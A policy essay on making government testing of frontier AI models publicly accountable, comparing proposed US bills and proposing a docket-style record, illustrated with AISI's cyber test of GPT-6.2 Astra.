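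The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also face assessments by private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessors would judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Readers would need the assessors' reasoning as well as their conclusion, because careful people can weigh the same evidence differently. But the bill would exempt the assessment reports and supporting materials given to the department from FOIA, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

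The July text gives assessors a good reason to report weaknesses. An organisation can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate protection, but not if it had already reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive some of the reports. The public could not read them, but an attorney general from the opposing party would have a strong reason to read them closely.

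Developers would redact their own published documents. The Commerce Department could set standards for justifying the redactions, and an under secretary would receive the unredacted versions and could check whether claims of secrecy were honest. But *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objects that the commerce secretary would appoint this person without any particular process. A secretary who wanted to protect a developer could pick somebody unlikely to challenge its redactions. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

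### The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Anthropic's draft

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The comparison covers testing, liability and timing, but mentions no duty to publish test findings in any of the three.

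Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. In September, Schiff (2026) had praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate risks, report them and ensure transparency, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

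Requiring approval helps the public record because the agency has to issue a dated decision. FOIA already requires federal agencies to make their final orders in individual cases public, except for exempt passages. A developer that was refused approval could sue, and the agency would then have to defend its reasons before a judge. But a developer that gets approval has no reason to sue, so unless the bill lets outsiders challenge approvals, overly lenient decisions would get the least scrutiny.

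The SAFE AI Act, a draft by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "increased transparency from frontier labs", incident reporting and due process, but does not promise that the evaluators would publish their findings.

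Evaluators who work inside a company would resemble the NRC's resident inspectors and would run the same risk of coming to share their hosts' outlook. The NRC limits that risk partly by publishing its inspectors' reports. If Congress placed evaluators in companies without requiring such reports, officials would have daily private contact with the developer and outsiders would have no public record to judge it by. The sponsors were still asking for comments in November, so they could add a duty to publish. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start.

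Anthropic privately circulated its own draft AI safety bill in Congress until Politico published it on October 16. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

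The government could block a model only for a foreseeable and imminent risk that met the casualty and damage thresholds in California's law, and it would have to convince a court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic told Politico that the draft contained proposals it had been advocating since June. The company has since promised to rewrite part of the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

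The draft has one accidental advantage for openness. Court filings are public unless a judge seals them, so a judge would rule on any claim of secrecy. The other bills seem to leave that decision mostly to developers and the Commerce Department. But few cases would reach a court, and in the rest only the evaluator, the developer and perhaps the department would have the result.

Any new regulator would also need a rule on recording its contacts with companies. In their August letter about the suspension of Anthropic's models, published by Senator Schiff's office, five senators asked how the administration recorded the changes it wanted developers to make to their models, particularly when it threatened export controls. An informal request can be an abuse of power, or it can be a favour, as when an official asks for a trivial change so that he can declare a serious problem solved. Only a record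 of the request would let anyone tell the difference.

### Registers, delayed release and outside reviewers

Drug companies often used to publish the trials that went well and leave the others unpublished. US law now requires the sponsors of most drug trials to enter them in a public database, ClinicalTrials.gov, soon after they start, and generally to post the results within a year of finishing. A register of AI tests could work the same way. The tester would list each model under a code name when it received the model, and add the real name when the model went on sale. Readers could then count the tests that never led to a report.

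A register also needs enforcement. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in the Lancet in 2020 that of about 4,200 trials with results due, 41% had posted them on time and 64% had posted them at all. The government had fined nobody. But researchers could count the missing results only because the register existed.

An AI tester could publish some documents later than others. The Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee publishes minutes three weeks after each meeting and full transcripts after about five years. An AI tester could publish its findings when the model is released, its correspondence with the developer a year later and its test questions once it stops using them. Documents published after five years would not help customers, who will have replaced the model several times by then, but the prospect of publication might still worry an official who expected to be in the same career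 at that point.

Someone other than the tester or the developer could also review the redactions. Britain's Information Commissioner can already order public bodies, including AISI's department, to release documents they have wrongly withheld, although a minister can overrule the order. In the United States, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel hears appeals when an agency refuses to declassify a document. But it generally cannot consider papers written by the sitting president's staff, so it may be unable to review the AI framework.

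Vetted researchers could read, on the public's behalf, material that can never be public. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers study internal data from the largest online platforms. A national regulator approves each researcher, who must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. The platform can ask for changes to a data request to protect trade secrets or security. Under a similar rule for AI, a university researcher could read AISI's full report on a model and publish an opinion on whether the public summary was fair.

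In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing released models in good faith. These researchers would not see the government's files, but they could produce results to compare with the government's, and developers could not easily stop them.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules calls for comparable transparency reports and third-party audits, which depend on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. The objection also applies here, but a register would avoid part of the problem because it can record that a test took place, and what the tester did, before anyone agrees on the best method.

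### A docket entry for GPT-6.2 Astra

On December 1, 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a hacking test on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had planned for attacks, had its security reviewed, and had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help.

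The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The table presents this test in the format of an NRC docket. It is based on AISI's public summary and the press coverage, and the full technical report may fill some of the gaps.

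| Line | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Published |
| Exact version of each model | Not given | Withheld |
| Dates when AISI had access | Not given | Withheld |
| What AISI tested | Whether a model could find and carry out an attack on Zero Energy by itself | Published |
| Conditions | Cyber safeguards off, no defenders, extra starting access because of a setup error | Published |
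| Headline result | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs | Published |
| OpenAI's reply to the findings | Not given | Withheld |
| Changes AISI then made to its report | Not given | Withheld |
| Changes OpenAI made to the model or its safeguards | Not given | Withheld |
| Calls and meetings with OpenAI | No log | Never recorded |
| Decision on release, and who made it | AISI had no decision to make | Never recorded |
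| Material withheld, and why | No list | Never recorded |
| Date of publication | December 1, 2026 | Published |

Some of the marks are inferences. AISI must know when it received the model, so the access dates are marked as withheld. If OpenAI sent no reply, the line for its reply should read "never recorded". An outsider cannot tell a withheld record from one that was never made, but could with an actual docket.

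What AISI published is good. It disclosed the setup error, even though it weakened a striking result. It also reported in its summary that safeguards were switched off, so readers can tell that the test does not show what a member of the public could do with the model. They can also compare the result with a published standard, although OpenAI wrote it. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

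Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also responded to the result with published advice that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

The record needs a line for the exact version because a score applies to only one version of a model. After UK AISI reported on Claude Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic gave the institute a newer version, which UK AISI found did better and was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks. Without a version number on the record, a developer could answer a bad result by claiming that its customers use a different model, and nobody outside could check.

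The lines on OpenAI's reply and AISI's changes are the most useful for detecting quiet accommodation. In an invented example, AISI sends OpenAI a draft on November 10 that calls the result "alarming". OpenAI replies on November 14 that the setup error makes this unfair, and the final report calls the result "notable". AISI might be right to agree, because the error did help the model. Readers could judge whether the error justified the softer word if the draft and OpenAI's letter were public, but from the final report alone they wouldn't know the wording had changed.

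### What the record would cost

Most of the work would go into removing sensitive details, because the tester already has the dates, versions and scores. To use invented numbers, if each entry took 60 hours of staff time at $100 an hour, it would cost $6,000, and 40 tests a year would cost $240,000. That is 2.4% of CAISI's budget and about 0.3% of AISI's.

Time is a bigger constraint than money. Testers have little of it before a release, and the engineers who can tell whether a sentence gives away an attack are the ones who should be testing the next model. The testing agency could file the dates and the model's code name immediately and the rest after the release. It could also shift much of the work to the developer by requiring, as the NRC does, a signed explanation for every passage the developer wants removed. Developers would probably request fewer redactions if they had to justify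 each one.

A log of every contact between AISI's staff and a developer's engineers would make the important messages hard to find, much as important NRC documents are hard to find among the many released each day. They may exchange dozens of messages a day during a test, most of them about passwords and broken software. A narrower rule could cover only the messages in which a developer comments on a finding, a draft or the date of publication. A developer could also raise these points by telephone, so the rule would have to require staff to write a short note of such calls.

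### What a tester without power cannot record

AISI could fill most of the empty lines in the table without any new law, if its agreements with developers allow it. It could not fill the line for the decision, because no British official decides whether OpenAI may release a model. So there is no order to publish, no list of conditions and no later inspection to show whether the developer met them. Under the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act, there could be an official decision to record.

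AISI also cannot record what a developer never shows it. A licensee that withholds a document from the NRC risks a fine or the loss of its licence, but a developer can decline to send AISI the newest version of its model. AISI could not require a sworn statement from a company that wants a passage removed, either. It would have to take the company's word, refuse and risk losing access, or put the request on the record.

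AISI could still record its own advice and what happened next. If it advised a developer on March 3 to strengthen a safeguard, the docket could show that date, the developer's answer and the model's release date. If the developer did not answer within 30 days, the entry could read "no reply". If a developer refused to provide a model, AISI could publish the date of its request and the refusal. Customers, journalists and ministers could then ask the developer why.
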